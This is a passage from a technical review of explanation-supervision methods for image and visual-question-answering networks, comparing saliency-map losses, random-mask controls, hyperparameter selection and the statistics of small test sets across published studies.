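The experiment produced a less extreme case. When ResNet-18 was trained on the strongest patch shortcut with all four losses, its accuracy on the shifted test rose. It also relied more on the item and less on the patch, and its maps moved onto the item. Yet DDS fell for every type of map. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted further towards the item than the network's behaviour did. The baseline's maps had been faithful because they highlighted the patch, which the baseline used.

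This drop in DDS could have another cause. A small patch disappears after a few deletions, but a coat can still be recognisable with a good part missing. A network that has switched from patches to coats will therefore tend to keep its answer longer as its most salient pixels are deleted, which would lower DDS even if its map is accurate.

With the strongest background shortcut, Sufficiency training raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the shifted test and its preference for the item, but fidelity (DDS) fell for all six kinds of map. The fidelity test fills deleted pixels with the average colour, as Sufficiency training does, so deletions may disturb these networks less. This is unlikely to fully explain the drop, because adding random noise to the pixels instead led to similar conclusions.

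In the other settings, none of the four objectives was reliably the best for fidelity. Invariance and Alignment improved fidelity for some of ResNet-18's gradient maps, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. ViT-B/16 often started with lower fidelity and gained more from training.

### Agreement with masks as a target

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret these results through Goodhart's law. They treat agreement between map and mask as a proxy for whether the network bases its answer on the item. When training optimises that agreement directly, the map can improve by 14 points while accuracy on the shifted test improves by 1.6 or less.

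The weaker gains for occlusion, LIME and SHAP fit this account, as do the cases in which fidelity fell. But the two figures measure different things, so points of saliency can't be converted into points of accuracy at a fixed rate. The comparison with Sufficiency is stronger evidence. Sufficiency used the same masks but produced smaller gains in plausibility and larger gains in accuracy.

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that constraining saliency maps can help when the mask marks what really determines the label, but they object to using the map as proof that the training worked. A map that highlights the patch is a useful warning in an ordinary network, but after training has optimised the map, the lack of a highlight is much weaker evidence that the network ignores the patch.

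The two approaches differ in a similar way on X-rays. In Viviano and colleagues' shifted tests, training on shuffled backgrounds raised AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.70 to 0.77 but lowered the maps' IoU from 0.40 to 0.38. GradMask, which penalizes gradients outside the mask, raised AUC to 0.74 and IoU to 0.57. For pneumonia, training on shuffled backgrounds raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.56 but lowered IoU from 0.10 to 0.07, while GradMask raised AUC to 0.49 and IoU to 0.17. The differences in AUC between the two methods are within the spread between runs, so only the difference in IoU is clear.

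### How the researchers chose λ

The reported accuracy gains are probably too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues appear to have chosen λ using the same shifted test on which they report accuracy. According to the main text and figure captions, they picked the value with the highest accuracy on that test. In an appendix, they instead describe tuning λ on the validation set, but the discussion repeats the first account, and the analyses of reliance, plausibility and fidelity all start from networks chosen that way.

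Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, criticised this practice in research on visual question answering, also citing Goodhart's law. A shifted test is meant to represent conditions that developers don't know in advance, so choosing settings on it is a subtle form of overfitting. The danger is greater than with an ordinary test because the best settings for the shifted images may differ greatly from those for the training images.

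As a rough estimate, if an objective has no effect and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over five runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best of five such averages will then be about 1.6 points above the true value, which equals the largest average gain from constraining the maps. Chance could produce the 4.8-point gain in the same way if the standard deviation between runs were about 9 points.

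Dembinsky and colleagues' true spread could be smaller than 3 points, but results on shifted tests tend to vary a lot. For enlarged hearts, the methods that Viviano and colleagues compared had standard deviations of 0.03–0.09 in AUC with a shift, and mostly about 0.01 without one. The gain from Sufficiency is therefore fairly secure, while the gain from Invariance and Alignment may be close to zero. Since every objective had the same five chances, the selection affects the ranking less than the size of the gains.

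The researchers also used a different rule to choose the baseline's checkpoint. They kept the one with the best validation accuracy, but for the other networks they kept the one with the lowest total loss, including the added objective. For Sufficiency, that loss includes performance on items without backgrounds, so it favours checkpoints that recognise clothing well. Some of the gain could come from picking a better checkpoint. Applying the Sufficiency rule to the baseline's checkpoints would show how much.

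Both problems are easy to fix because the images are artificial. The researchers could generate another 5,000 with random shortcuts, use those to choose λ and the checkpoint, and use the shifted test only for the final score.

The range of λ may also have been too narrow for the map-constraining objectives. The Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially in the ViT, so even λ = 1 gave it little weight. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the range sufficient because small values already changed the maps and larger ones added little, but accuracy might still change further at a larger λ.

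### Plain gradients and artificial images

Dembinsky and colleagues trained only one kind of saliency map, the plain input gradient, which can miss a shortcut completely. Suppose a patch pixel with brightness x adds min(1, 2x) to a class score. At x = 0.9, the pixel adds 1 and the gradient is zero, because a slightly brighter or darker pixel would still add 1. A gradient penalty would therefore be zero for this pixel, even though blacking it out would lower the score by 1.

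*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this by penalising the largest gradient found when the irrelevant pixels change within a set range. In the example, lowering x to 0.4 would reveal a gradient of 2. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so the method approximates it by sampling random changes, searching with gradients or calculating an upper bound. It was on average 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods, on tasks that included planted shortcuts. The weak accuracy gains from Invariance and Alignment may therefore be due more to their use of plain gradients than to constraining explanations in general.

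Results on artificial images also may not carry over to real ones. Viviano and colleagues found that accuracy and IoU rose together when networks counted crosses in images where a corner marker gave the answer, but this relationship disappeared on X-rays. The images with pasted clothing are also much simpler than medical images. Their masks are exact, and in two of the three cases the shortcut lies entirely outside the mask. Sufficiency depends on this separation, and a loose box on an X-ray may not provide it.

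## Random, poor and learned masks

An explanation loss can raise accuracy even when its masks are wrong. Any extra penalty makes it harder for a network to fit every quirk of its training data, which often improves accuracy on new images. This effect is called regularisation. Researchers can test for it by repeating the training with random masks. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain didn't depend on the network learning the right reasons. A 2020 experiment suggests how much this control can matter.

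### Random regions in question answering

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two explanation losses that had raised accuracy by 8–10 points on VQA-CP v2, a test in which answer frequencies differ from those in the training data. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is more common in the training data and "yes" in the test data, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly.

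Both losses use the gradient of an answer's score with respect to each region of the photograph. HINT penalises the network when these gradients rank the regions differently from people. SCR penalises the network when a region people consider unimportant has a larger gradient than an important one. It also penalises the network when the region that contributes most to the right answer contributes even more to a wrong one.

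Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the same network with human importance scores, with those scores reversed so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and with random scores. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The unshifted test is VQA v2, where each answer is about as common in the test data as in training.

| Importance scores | HINT, shifted (%) | SCR, shifted (%) | HINT, unshifted (%) | SCR, unshifted (%) |
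|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On the shifted test, the versions of each method differed by at most 0.2 points, and no difference was statistically significant. Without the shift, every version was less accurate than the baseline. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training data also fell, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses make the network rely less on how common each answer was in training, which helps only when those frequencies change in the test data.

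To test this idea, they dropped the importance scores and used a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, including the right one, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% with the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data.

The formula for this penalty doesn't fully explain the gain. Suppose an answer is right for a share q of the questions that look alike to the network. The ordinary loss is lowest when the network gives that answer a probability of q. With the penalty at weight λ, the loss is lowest at q / (1 + λ). All the probabilities shrink by the same factor, so the top answer stays the same. The gain must come from what happens before training reaches this minimum, or from limits on what the network can represent.

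Human and random cues also had different effects on different types of question, but these differences cancel out in the overall scores. On yes-or-no questions, SCR scored 70.3% with human cues and 74.7% with random ones. On open questions other than counting, it scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, against 47.2% for the baseline. Random cues did better on the yes-or-no questions, where forgetting the common answer is enough, and worse on the open questions, where the network has to recognise something in the picture.

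Human cues also barely changed the networks' explanations. With HINT, the rank correlation between the gradients and the human scores rose only from 0.01 to 0.10. For 70% of the questions the network answered correctly, the region with the largest gradient was not among the three most relevant. The experiment shows that accuracy can rise without the right reasons, but it can't show how much those reasons would have added, because the networks hardly learned them.

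### VisFIS and its random controls

Two years later, Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS partly in response to these results. Its objective adds the four losses that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested singly to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_class + λ₁ · Sufficiency + λ₂ · Uncertainty + λ₃ · Alignment + λ₄ · Invariance

They tested it on three sets of questions. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with exact masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT use real photographs. The main network was UpDn, which Shrestha and colleagues had used. Each cell gives accuracy on the in-distribution test, then on the shifted test.

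| Training | CLEVR-XAI (%) | GQA (%) | VQA-HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| VisFIS, correct masks | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random masks | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

With random masks, VisFIS was less accurate than training on labels alone, so regularisation can't explain its gains. HINT and SCR did not significantly beat the better of the two label-only methods on any of the three sets.

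The random control can itself teach the network a shortcut, however. Each image keeps the same random mask throughout training, and the sufficiency loss trains the network to give the right answer from whatever the mask leaves visible. If the question is about the colour of a cube and the mask hides the cube, the network can only learn which colour is the most common answer, and relying on that lowers accuracy on the shifted test. The fall below the baseline shows that a bad mask can do harm, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from hiding parts of the image.

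The method in the second row of the table is a better control for that purpose because it hides different regions each time. On shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, it gained 2.3 points over training on labels alone. Training for sufficiency with the correct masks, without the other three losses, gained 4.1 points, so more than half of that gain was available without any masks. The full VisFIS objective gained 7.0 points, about a third of which was available without masks.

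Ying and colleagues also randomised the masks for one loss at a time and kept the other three correct. Shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random masks for Sufficiency, to 39.6% for Alignment and to 41.9% for Uncertainty. With random masks for Invariance, it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with the correct ones. This suggests that the Invariance loss may work as a plain regulariser or have no effect. Training with only the other three losses would help show which, but the published comparisons don't include this.

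The gain also depends on how the questions are divided between training and testing. On three other random divisions of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised shifted accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 points on the original division. With LXMERT, a stronger transformer network, the gain was 1.1 points. The alignment loss had a weight of one millionth in that test, so agreement between maps and masks probably contributed very little.

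### Plausible maps that are also faithful

Ying and colleagues wanted to know why correct masks help. Across their networks on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 (margin of error 0.19). They then grouped four million individual test predictions by the fidelity of the saliency map. They measured fidelity in two ways, by whether the network stayed confident when it saw only the regions the map ranked highest, and by whether its confidence fell when those regions were removed.

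When fidelity was high, predictions with the most plausible maps were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with the least plausible maps. Plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy when fidelity was low. This makes sense, because a map that misrepresents which parts of the image the network used can't show whether they were the right ones.

Ying and colleagues suggest that masks improve accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible, but they note that the trends need not be causal. An easy question could produce both a right answer and a good map. Their averages also fit the suggestion poorly. VisFIS had the highest accuracy of the versions they compared on CLEVR-XAI, but its maps had an average rank correlation with the masks of only 0.23, compared with 0.29 for training on labels alone. Training with the alignment loss alone gave the most plausible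 maps, with a correlation of 0.37, and an accuracy of 41.6% on the shifted data.

The explanation scores also didn't help predict which networks would do well on the shifted test. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy, and adding plausibility and fidelity to the prediction gave 0.861.

### Cues that were wrong all along

Some of the weak results in question answering may come from poor masks. UpDn receives the photograph as a list of objects that another program has detected. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that this list contained everything needed to answer only 30% of the GQA training questions they used. Matching masks to objects by position also marked too many objects as relevant, an average of 5.4 per question when only 2.6 were. These errors are far larger than those from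 the enlarged boxes in the VOC experiments or the noisy outlines that RES was designed to handle.

Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and marked only the objects that matched in both position and content. They then measured shifted accuracy on test questions for which the detected objects were complete. VisFIS beat a baseline trained on the same data by 1.7 points under the usual conditions and by 6.3 with the corrections. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. When they kept the added objects but went back to matching by position, VisFIS gained 3.9 points, so more accurate marks helped beyond the effect of adding objects.

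The corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, which uses the same kind of human attention map as HINT. VQA-HAT's questions rely more on common sense, and it is less clear which objects they require. Pointing to poor cues therefore only partly answers Shrestha and colleagues, whose HINT experiments used such maps.

### Arbitrary masks in image classifiers

The regulariser explanation is more likely to hold for visual question answering than for image classification. The shortcut in VQA-CP is in the wording of the question, so no mask on the photograph can mark it. Anything that makes the network rely less on common answers will help, wherever the mask lies. In image classification, when the shortcut is a coloured square in the corner of the image, the position of the mask should matter much more.

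Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues tested this in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), using handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Each training image had a square that gave away the label, but the square was misleading at test time. The baseline scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothing. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in points, averaged over five runs. RBR is a penalty on maps made from second derivatives, and CDEP is one of the losses that Zhang and colleagues used in the ResNet and transformer comparison.

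| Method | Digits, arbitrary masks | Digits, correct masks | Clothing, arbitrary masks | Clothing, correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right reasons" penalty | +3.3 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +31.1 |
| The same penalty on Grad-CAM | −4.2 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +29.3 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +18.4 |

Nearly all of the gain from the "right reasons" penalty depended on correct masks. CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones on digits, and two-thirds as much on clothing, so most of its benefit here looks like regularisation. Friedrich and colleagues say that CDEP fails this sanity check. Regularisation can therefore explain the gain from one explanation loss but not from another on the same images, so a random-mask control for one method is weak evidence about other methods.

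With the "right reasons" penalty, masks that covered only part of the square worked about as well as complete masks on digits, with a gain of 19.6 points. On clothing, the gain was 24.2 points, somewhat less than with complete masks. This agrees with the VOC finding that sparse annotation can be enough.

*GazeAct* (2026) applies a wider set of controls to robots that learn to handle objects. Its explanation loss trains the robot's attention to match a map of recorded human gaze. The controls replaced this map with a uniform map, a map concentrated on the centre of the image, or the output of a program that predicts where people look. Human gaze gave the highest success rate on every task. The uniform map adds a penalty without any information about the scene, and the central map tests whether it is enough to know that important things tend to be in the middle. Most image-classification studies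 use neither of these two controls.

### Better maps and better accuracy on X-rays

If networks gain accuracy by learning the right reasons, the training methods that produce the best maps should also give the best accuracy on shifted test data. Viviano and colleagues tried to confirm this in 2019 and found little evidence for it on X-rays.

A ResNet-18 was trained in six ways, ten times each. In the cross-counting task, a corner marker indicated the correct answer in the training images but was reversed in the test images. The baseline relied on the marker so completely that its AUC was near zero. Networks with better maps were also more accurate.

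In the shifted X-ray test for enlarged hearts, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two hospitals' X-rays differed. For pneumonia, it was a set of boxes drawn by experts. ActDiff matches the network's internal features for the whole image and a scrambled copy. The adversarial method has the same aim but uses a second network trained to tell the two apart.

| Training | Heart AUC | Heart IoU | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia IoU |
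|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only scrambled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| "Right reasons" penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and IoU is about 0.4 for hearts and −0.2 for pneumonia, but with so few rows, neither differs reliably from zero. For pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUC but a lower IoU than the baseline, while GradMask had the best IoU but did no better than guessing.

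Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask that also occurs outside it, and will then respond to the pattern in both places at test time. The second is that the shortcut may lie within the mask, like the colour casts on clothing, or have no definite location. A change of viewing angle, for example, alters the whole X-ray, including the lungs.

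The pneumonia experiment is also a weak test of the link because IoU never rose above 0.17, so none of the methods produced maps that agreed well with the boxes. Good maps might still make a difference. The gains in AUC may be too high as well, because the researchers chose λ and other settings on validation images that also had the reversed pattern.

Unchanged accuracy does not show that a network's reasoning improved, either. Friedrich and colleagues found, using photographs of skin lesions, that saliency maps can be altered greatly with little loss of accuracy.

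### ALIGN's learned masks

Human masks are expensive and imperfect, so if mask quality matters, a network could learn to draw the masks instead. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALIGN, which trains a mask-maker and a classifier together without human masks. The paper has appeared or will appear in the proceedings of AAAI 2026, a general AI conference.

The mask-maker is a small convolutional network that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Let M be this mask, x the image and p the classifier's probability for the correct class. The mask-maker tries to make the following difference as large as possible:

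D = p(x ⊙ M) − p(x ⊙ (1 − M))

The first term is the classifier's confidence when it sees only the marked area, and the second is its confidence when it sees only the rest. The loss for the mask-maker is

L_mask = (1 − D)² + 10 · (size of the mask) + (roughness of the mask)

If the classifier is 90% confident from the marked area and 30% confident from the rest, D is 0.6 and the first part of the loss is 0.16. The size term stops the mask from covering the whole image, and the roughness term penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.

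The classifier's loss also has three parts:

L = L_class + λ · L_exp + λ · L_mix

L_exp is the cross-entropy between the Grad-CAM map and the learned mask. L_mix is computed on a blend of two images of the same class, and penalises the network if the blended image's map differs from a blend of the two original images' maps. It also includes the classification loss on the blended image and a penalty on large maps. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for one benchmark and 0.2 for the other.

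The classifier first trains alone for 200 iterations, so that the mask-maker has something sensible to learn from. For another 100 iterations, each step updates the mask-maker while the classifier stays fixed, then updates the classifier using the new masks.

This scheme is circular in a way that using human masks is not. Suppose a coloured patch reveals the class in every training image, and the classifier is 95% confident when it sees only the patch and 20% confident when it sees everything else. A mask over the patch gives D = 0.75 and a first term of 0.06, while a mask over the object that excludes the patch gives D = −0.75 and a first term of 3.06. The mask-maker would therefore mark the patch, and the explanation loss would train the classifier to rely on it even more.

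### The argument about mask quality

Hong and colleagues support ALIGN with a theoretical comparison of three classifiers. One can use the whole image, one uses all of the relevant object, and one uses only part of the object because its masks are too narrow. They argue that the two classifiers confined to the object are less sensitive to a change of background, and that using the whole object gives higher in-distribution accuracy than using part of it.

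One of the steps bounds how much the squared error can change when the background shifts. If labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1 and the average squared label stays the same, the bound is

change in error ≤ 4 · |average prediction after the shift − average prediction before it|

This bound is false as stated. Suppose half the labels are 1 and half are −1, and the object always determines the label. The background matches the label in training but is its opposite in testing, and the classifier follows the background, which is the kind of shortcut explanation supervision is supposed to remove. The classifier's average prediction is zero in both cases, so the bound allows no change in error. But its squared error goes from 0 on every training image to 4 on every test image.

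The general conclusion holds without the bound, since a classifier that completely ignores the background can't be affected by a new one. The comparison between the whole object and part of it is also sound, because extra information can't make the best possible classifier worse. For the same reason, however, the theory doesn't predict that better masks will raise in-distribution accuracy above that of an ideal baseline.

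Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside each mask and tested classifiers they had already trained. They compared the learned masks with those from SAM (Segment Anything Model), a general program for outlining objects. They report that an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 85.4% and 80.8% on two collections of photographs without blurring. It scored 85.9% and 81.1% with the learned masks, and 80.0% and 75.1% with SAM's masks, which had removed useful evidence. But this test favours the learned masks, because the mask-maker is trained to keep whatever a classifier needs. The learned masks had a much narrower advantage when four volunteers compared the two kinds by eye, winning 149 times and losing 115 times.

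### ALIGN's results and the need for human masks

Hong and colleagues used two benchmarks and only one backbone, ResNet-18. VLCS has about 25,000 images in five classes from four photo collections. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 images in ten classes, taken by wildlife cameras at four locations. They trained on one collection or location at a time, then tested on held-out images from the same source and on images from the other three. The table gives accuracies averaged over the individual results.

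| Training | VLCS, same source (%) | Terra, same source (%) | VLCS, other sources (%) | Terra, other sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.7 | 78.9 | 64.6 | 31.1 |
| ALIGN without the explanation loss | 86.9 | 78.7 | 64.2 | 32.7 |
| SAM masks | 85.7 | 78.6 | — | — |
| Image brightness as the mask | 86.4 | 78.4 | — | — |
| ALIGN | 87.4 | 81.0 | 65.9 | 31.8 |

The second row matches DRE's results to the hundredth of a point. DRE is an earlier method that uses the same kind of blending, and the figures for other sources in that row are DRE's.

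On images from the same source, ALIGN was more accurate than the baseline by 0.7 points on VLCS and 2.1 points on Terra Incognita. The gains were uneven, and at one camera location accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.5%. Hong and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. One comparison method also has the same four scores on two photo collections, which suggests a copying error.

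The SAM and brightness rows are the paper's closest equivalent to a poor-mask control. Marking bright pixels as relevant makes no sense as an explanation, yet doing so gave higher accuracy than SAM's masks in six of the eight sources. Hong and colleagues write that both kinds of fixed mask improve on training without the explanation loss, but average accuracy was slightly lower with either mask than without the loss. SAM's masks raised the average AUC by 0.3 points, while brightness masks lowered it by 1.5. A generic penalty therefore doesn't explain ALIGN's higher accuracy, and the benefit seems to depend on masks fitted to the classifier.

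ALIGN's results in new surroundings are less convincing because they depend on the benchmark and the score. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight of the 12 VLCS tests but in only one of the 12 on Terra Incognita, where three other methods that need no human masks had higher average accuracy. The pattern reversed for AUC, where ALIGN was 1.5 points below the baseline on VLCS and 5.7 points above it on Terra Incognita.

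ALIGN shows that a learned mask can bring a small gain without human annotation, but Hong and colleagues did not test human masks on the same images, so it is unclear which would help more. In Chefer and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the automatic masks that matched human ones came from a separate program, which avoids ALIGN's circularity.

Human masks are harder to replace when a shortcut works on every training image. On Waterbirds-100, only the boxes indicated whether the task was to classify the bird or the background, and a method that learns masks from the labels alone cannot determine which.

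## Comparing results across tasks

In the main experiments, accuracy falls by up to about 3 points or rises by up to about 5, while explanation scores nearly always improve. The table below compares representative results. The gender and scene results come from Gao and colleagues (2022), the VOC and Waterbirds-100 results from Rao and colleagues (2023), the action results from Zhang and colleagues (2024), the X-ray results from *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), and the clothing results from Dembinsky and colleagues (2026). On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested the harmonizer, and Chefer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned with masks. The VGG-16 figures compare a harmonized network from *Adversarial alignment* (2023) with an ordinary one from Wizwand's table.

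All changes are in percentage points, with scores that run from 0 to 1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Backbone | Training images | Loss | Accuracy change | Explanation change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ResNet-50 | 100 | RES-G | +2.98 | IoU +9.3 | In-distribution |
| Scenes | ResNet-50 | 100 | RES-G | +2.49 | IoU +7.4 | In-distribution |
| VOC objects | B-cos ResNet-50 | 2,501 (25 with boxes) | Energy | −0.3 (F1) | EPG up to +23.0 | In-distribution |
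| Bird type, Waterbirds-100 | B-cos ResNet-50 | 4,795 (about 48 with boxes) | Energy | +2.5 | Sample maps only | Shifted |
| Actions | ResNet-18 | 11,511 in all (1,185 with masks) | HAICS | −3.2 | IoU +1.8 | In-distribution |
| 14 chest abnormalities | EfficientNet-B1 | 12,000 | Grad-CAM loss, λ = 1 | +0.2 (micro-F1) | All-saliency precision +48.5 | In-distribution |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | about 1.3 million | Harmonizer | about +4 | Agreement with people +43.9 | In-distribution |
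| ImageNet | VGG-16 | about 1.3 million | Harmonizer | about −2 | Agreement with people about +26 | In-distribution |
| ImageNet | Seven transformers | 1,500 for fine-tuning | Relevance maps, human masks | −0.8 | IoU +8.7 | In-distribution |
| ObjectNet | The same seven | The same 1,500 | The same | +5.0 | The same maps | Shifted |
| Clothing with shortcuts | ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 | 20,000 | Sufficiency | up to +4.8 | Modest gain | Shifted |
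| Clothing with shortcuts | ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 | 20,000 | Invariance, Alignment | up to +1.6 | Saliency on item up to +14 | Shifted |

An average of the accuracy column would mean very little, because the column mixes accuracy with F1, typical results with best cases, and ordinary tests with shifted ones. For the seven transformers, the changes of −0.8 on ImageNet and +5.0 on ObjectNet average to +2.1, which matches neither result. The two figures can be combined for a stated mix of images. The fine-tuned networks are more accurate overall when more than about 14% of the images are like ObjectNet's and the rest are like ImageNet's (0.8 / 5.8).

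The accuracy gains from different losses can't simply be added together. Ying and colleagues found in 2022 that the Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment losses, each used alone, raised accuracy on shifted CLEVR-XAI questions by 4.1, 1.5, 2.1 and 4.8 points. These gains sum to 12.5 points, but using all four losses together raised accuracy by only 7.0. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the combined objective reduced in-distribution accuracy by a comparatively large amount, and they suspect that the losses interfere with each other.

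### Points, errors and percentages

RES-G's gains of 2.98 and 2.49 points look alike, but they start from very different baselines. The ordinary network got 31.65% of the gender images wrong and only 6.58% of the scenes. The shares of errors that RES-G removed are

gender: 2.98 / 31.65 ≈ 9%

scenes: 2.49 / 6.58 ≈ 38%

Gao and colleagues describe the same gains as 4% for gender and 3% for scenes. Those are gains relative to the original accuracy (2.98 / 68.35 and 2.49 / 93.42). The gender result looks slightly better by that measure, but the scene result looks four times better when measured by the share of errors removed.

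If every mistake matters, the error rate is usually more useful than accuracy, but it can make small differences look large. Raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the error rate, even though the difference on 750 images is only about four images.

The choice of scale also affects how the ImageNet trade-off looks. The seven transformers gained six times as many percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet as they lost on ImageNet. But their error rates started at an average of about 18% on ImageNet and 64% on ObjectNet, so they made about 4.5% more errors on ImageNet and 8% fewer on ObjectNet. In these relative terms, the gain was less than twice the loss.

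### What 750 test images can show

A test set is a sample, and another 750 photographs would give a somewhat different accuracy. For a network with accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7 and n = 750, this is about 1.7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.3 points either way.

The ± figures in the RES results give the spread over five training runs (1.00 point for the gender baseline and 0.53 for RES-G), so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test photographs. If those photographs happen to be easy, all five runs score too high and the spread stays small. Luck in training is unlikely to explain the gender gain, since it gives the difference between the two five-run averages a standard error of only about 0.5 points.

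Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of photographs would give their difference a standard error of 2.4 points, and a gain of 2.98 would then be unconvincing. But both networks saw the same photographs. An image that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference, so only the disagreements matter. If RES-G alone is right on b images and the baseline alone is right on c, then

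difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

On the gender task, RES-G classifies about 22 more images correctly than the baseline. If the two networks disagree on 60 images, with RES-G right on 41 and the baseline on 19, the standard error is 1.0 point and the gain is nearly three times as large. If they disagree on 200, split 111 to 89, the standard error is 1.9 points and chance becomes a plausible explanation. Gao and colleagues report only each network's total, so either case is possible.

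The gain on the scene task is more reliable. The baseline made about 49 errors and RES-G about 31, so they can disagree on at most 80 images. Even if they disagreed on all 80, the standard error would be 1.2 points, about half the gain. This rough calculation treats the five-run averages as single networks, but it shows how much publishing two more numbers, b and c, could settle.

### When a drop is "not significant"

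Faruqui and Dubey write that explanation supervision improved their saliency maps "without significantly degrading predictive performance", but they report no significance test for accuracy. Even if a test found no significant drop, accuracy could still have fallen, because the test might have included too few images to detect the loss.

Suppose a network trained with an explanation loss scores 1 point below its baseline on 750 images, and the two disagree on 75 of them. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.3 to +1.3 points. The drop isn't statistically significant, but a loss of 3 points is compatible with the data.

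Before looking at the results, researchers can decide how large a loss in accuracy would be acceptable, say 1 point. They can then conclude that the new network is "not meaningfully worse" only if the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −1. To claim that the accuracies are equivalent, they would need the interval to lie between −1 and +1. If two networks disagree on 10% of images and their measured accuracies are identical, researchers need about 3,800 test images to get an interval that narrow. With 750 images, the interval extends 2.3 points either side of zero.

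Chefer and colleagues come closest to setting a margin for acceptable loss in advance, since they accepted a 2–3% drop in validation accuracy. But they used this rule to choose the learning rate, and on 414 validation images it amounts to only 8–12 photographs. ImageNet's 50,000 test images allow a much finer comparison. If the margin were 1 point, the average loss of 0.8 points would fall within it, but three of the seven networks would fail, with losses of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6 points.

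The acceptable margin of accuracy loss depends on what the classifier is for. Faruqui and Dubey describe a drop of about 1% in peak validation accuracy as "compensated" by better explanations. That judgement may be reasonable, but it depends on what matters to a hospital, which can't be determined from statistics.

### How tuning hides a cost

Many papers choose λ, or a similar setting, by validation accuracy and then report one network. Here is how that could look with made-up results:

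| λ | Accuracy (%) | EPG score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 90.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 0.80 |

Selecting the network by accuracy gives λ = 0.1, and the paper reports that both scores improved. The Pareto front contains the networks at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On this front, accuracy is 1 point below the baseline at an EPG score of 0.70 and 3.5 points below it at 0.80. The 0.2-point gain at λ = 0.1 may be due to chance, since it is the best of three attempts.

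The RES table has this limitation, since it can't show how much accuracy would have been lost by improving the map further. The front that Rao and colleagues plotted for VOC does show such losses. But the front uses three scores, so a network can be on it because of its IoU alone and still look poor on a plot of EPG against F1.

Sometimes the front is nearly flat. In *Adversarial alignment*, only two of the harmonized ConvNeXt-Tiny networks are on it. One agrees with people 1.3 points more than the other and is 0.1 points less accurate.

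Dembinsky and colleagues also tried choosing λ by plausibility, fidelity or reliance on the clothing instead of by shifted accuracy. The criterion used could change which loss appeared most successful, so two papers with identical networks could recommend different losses.

### Means, medians and wins

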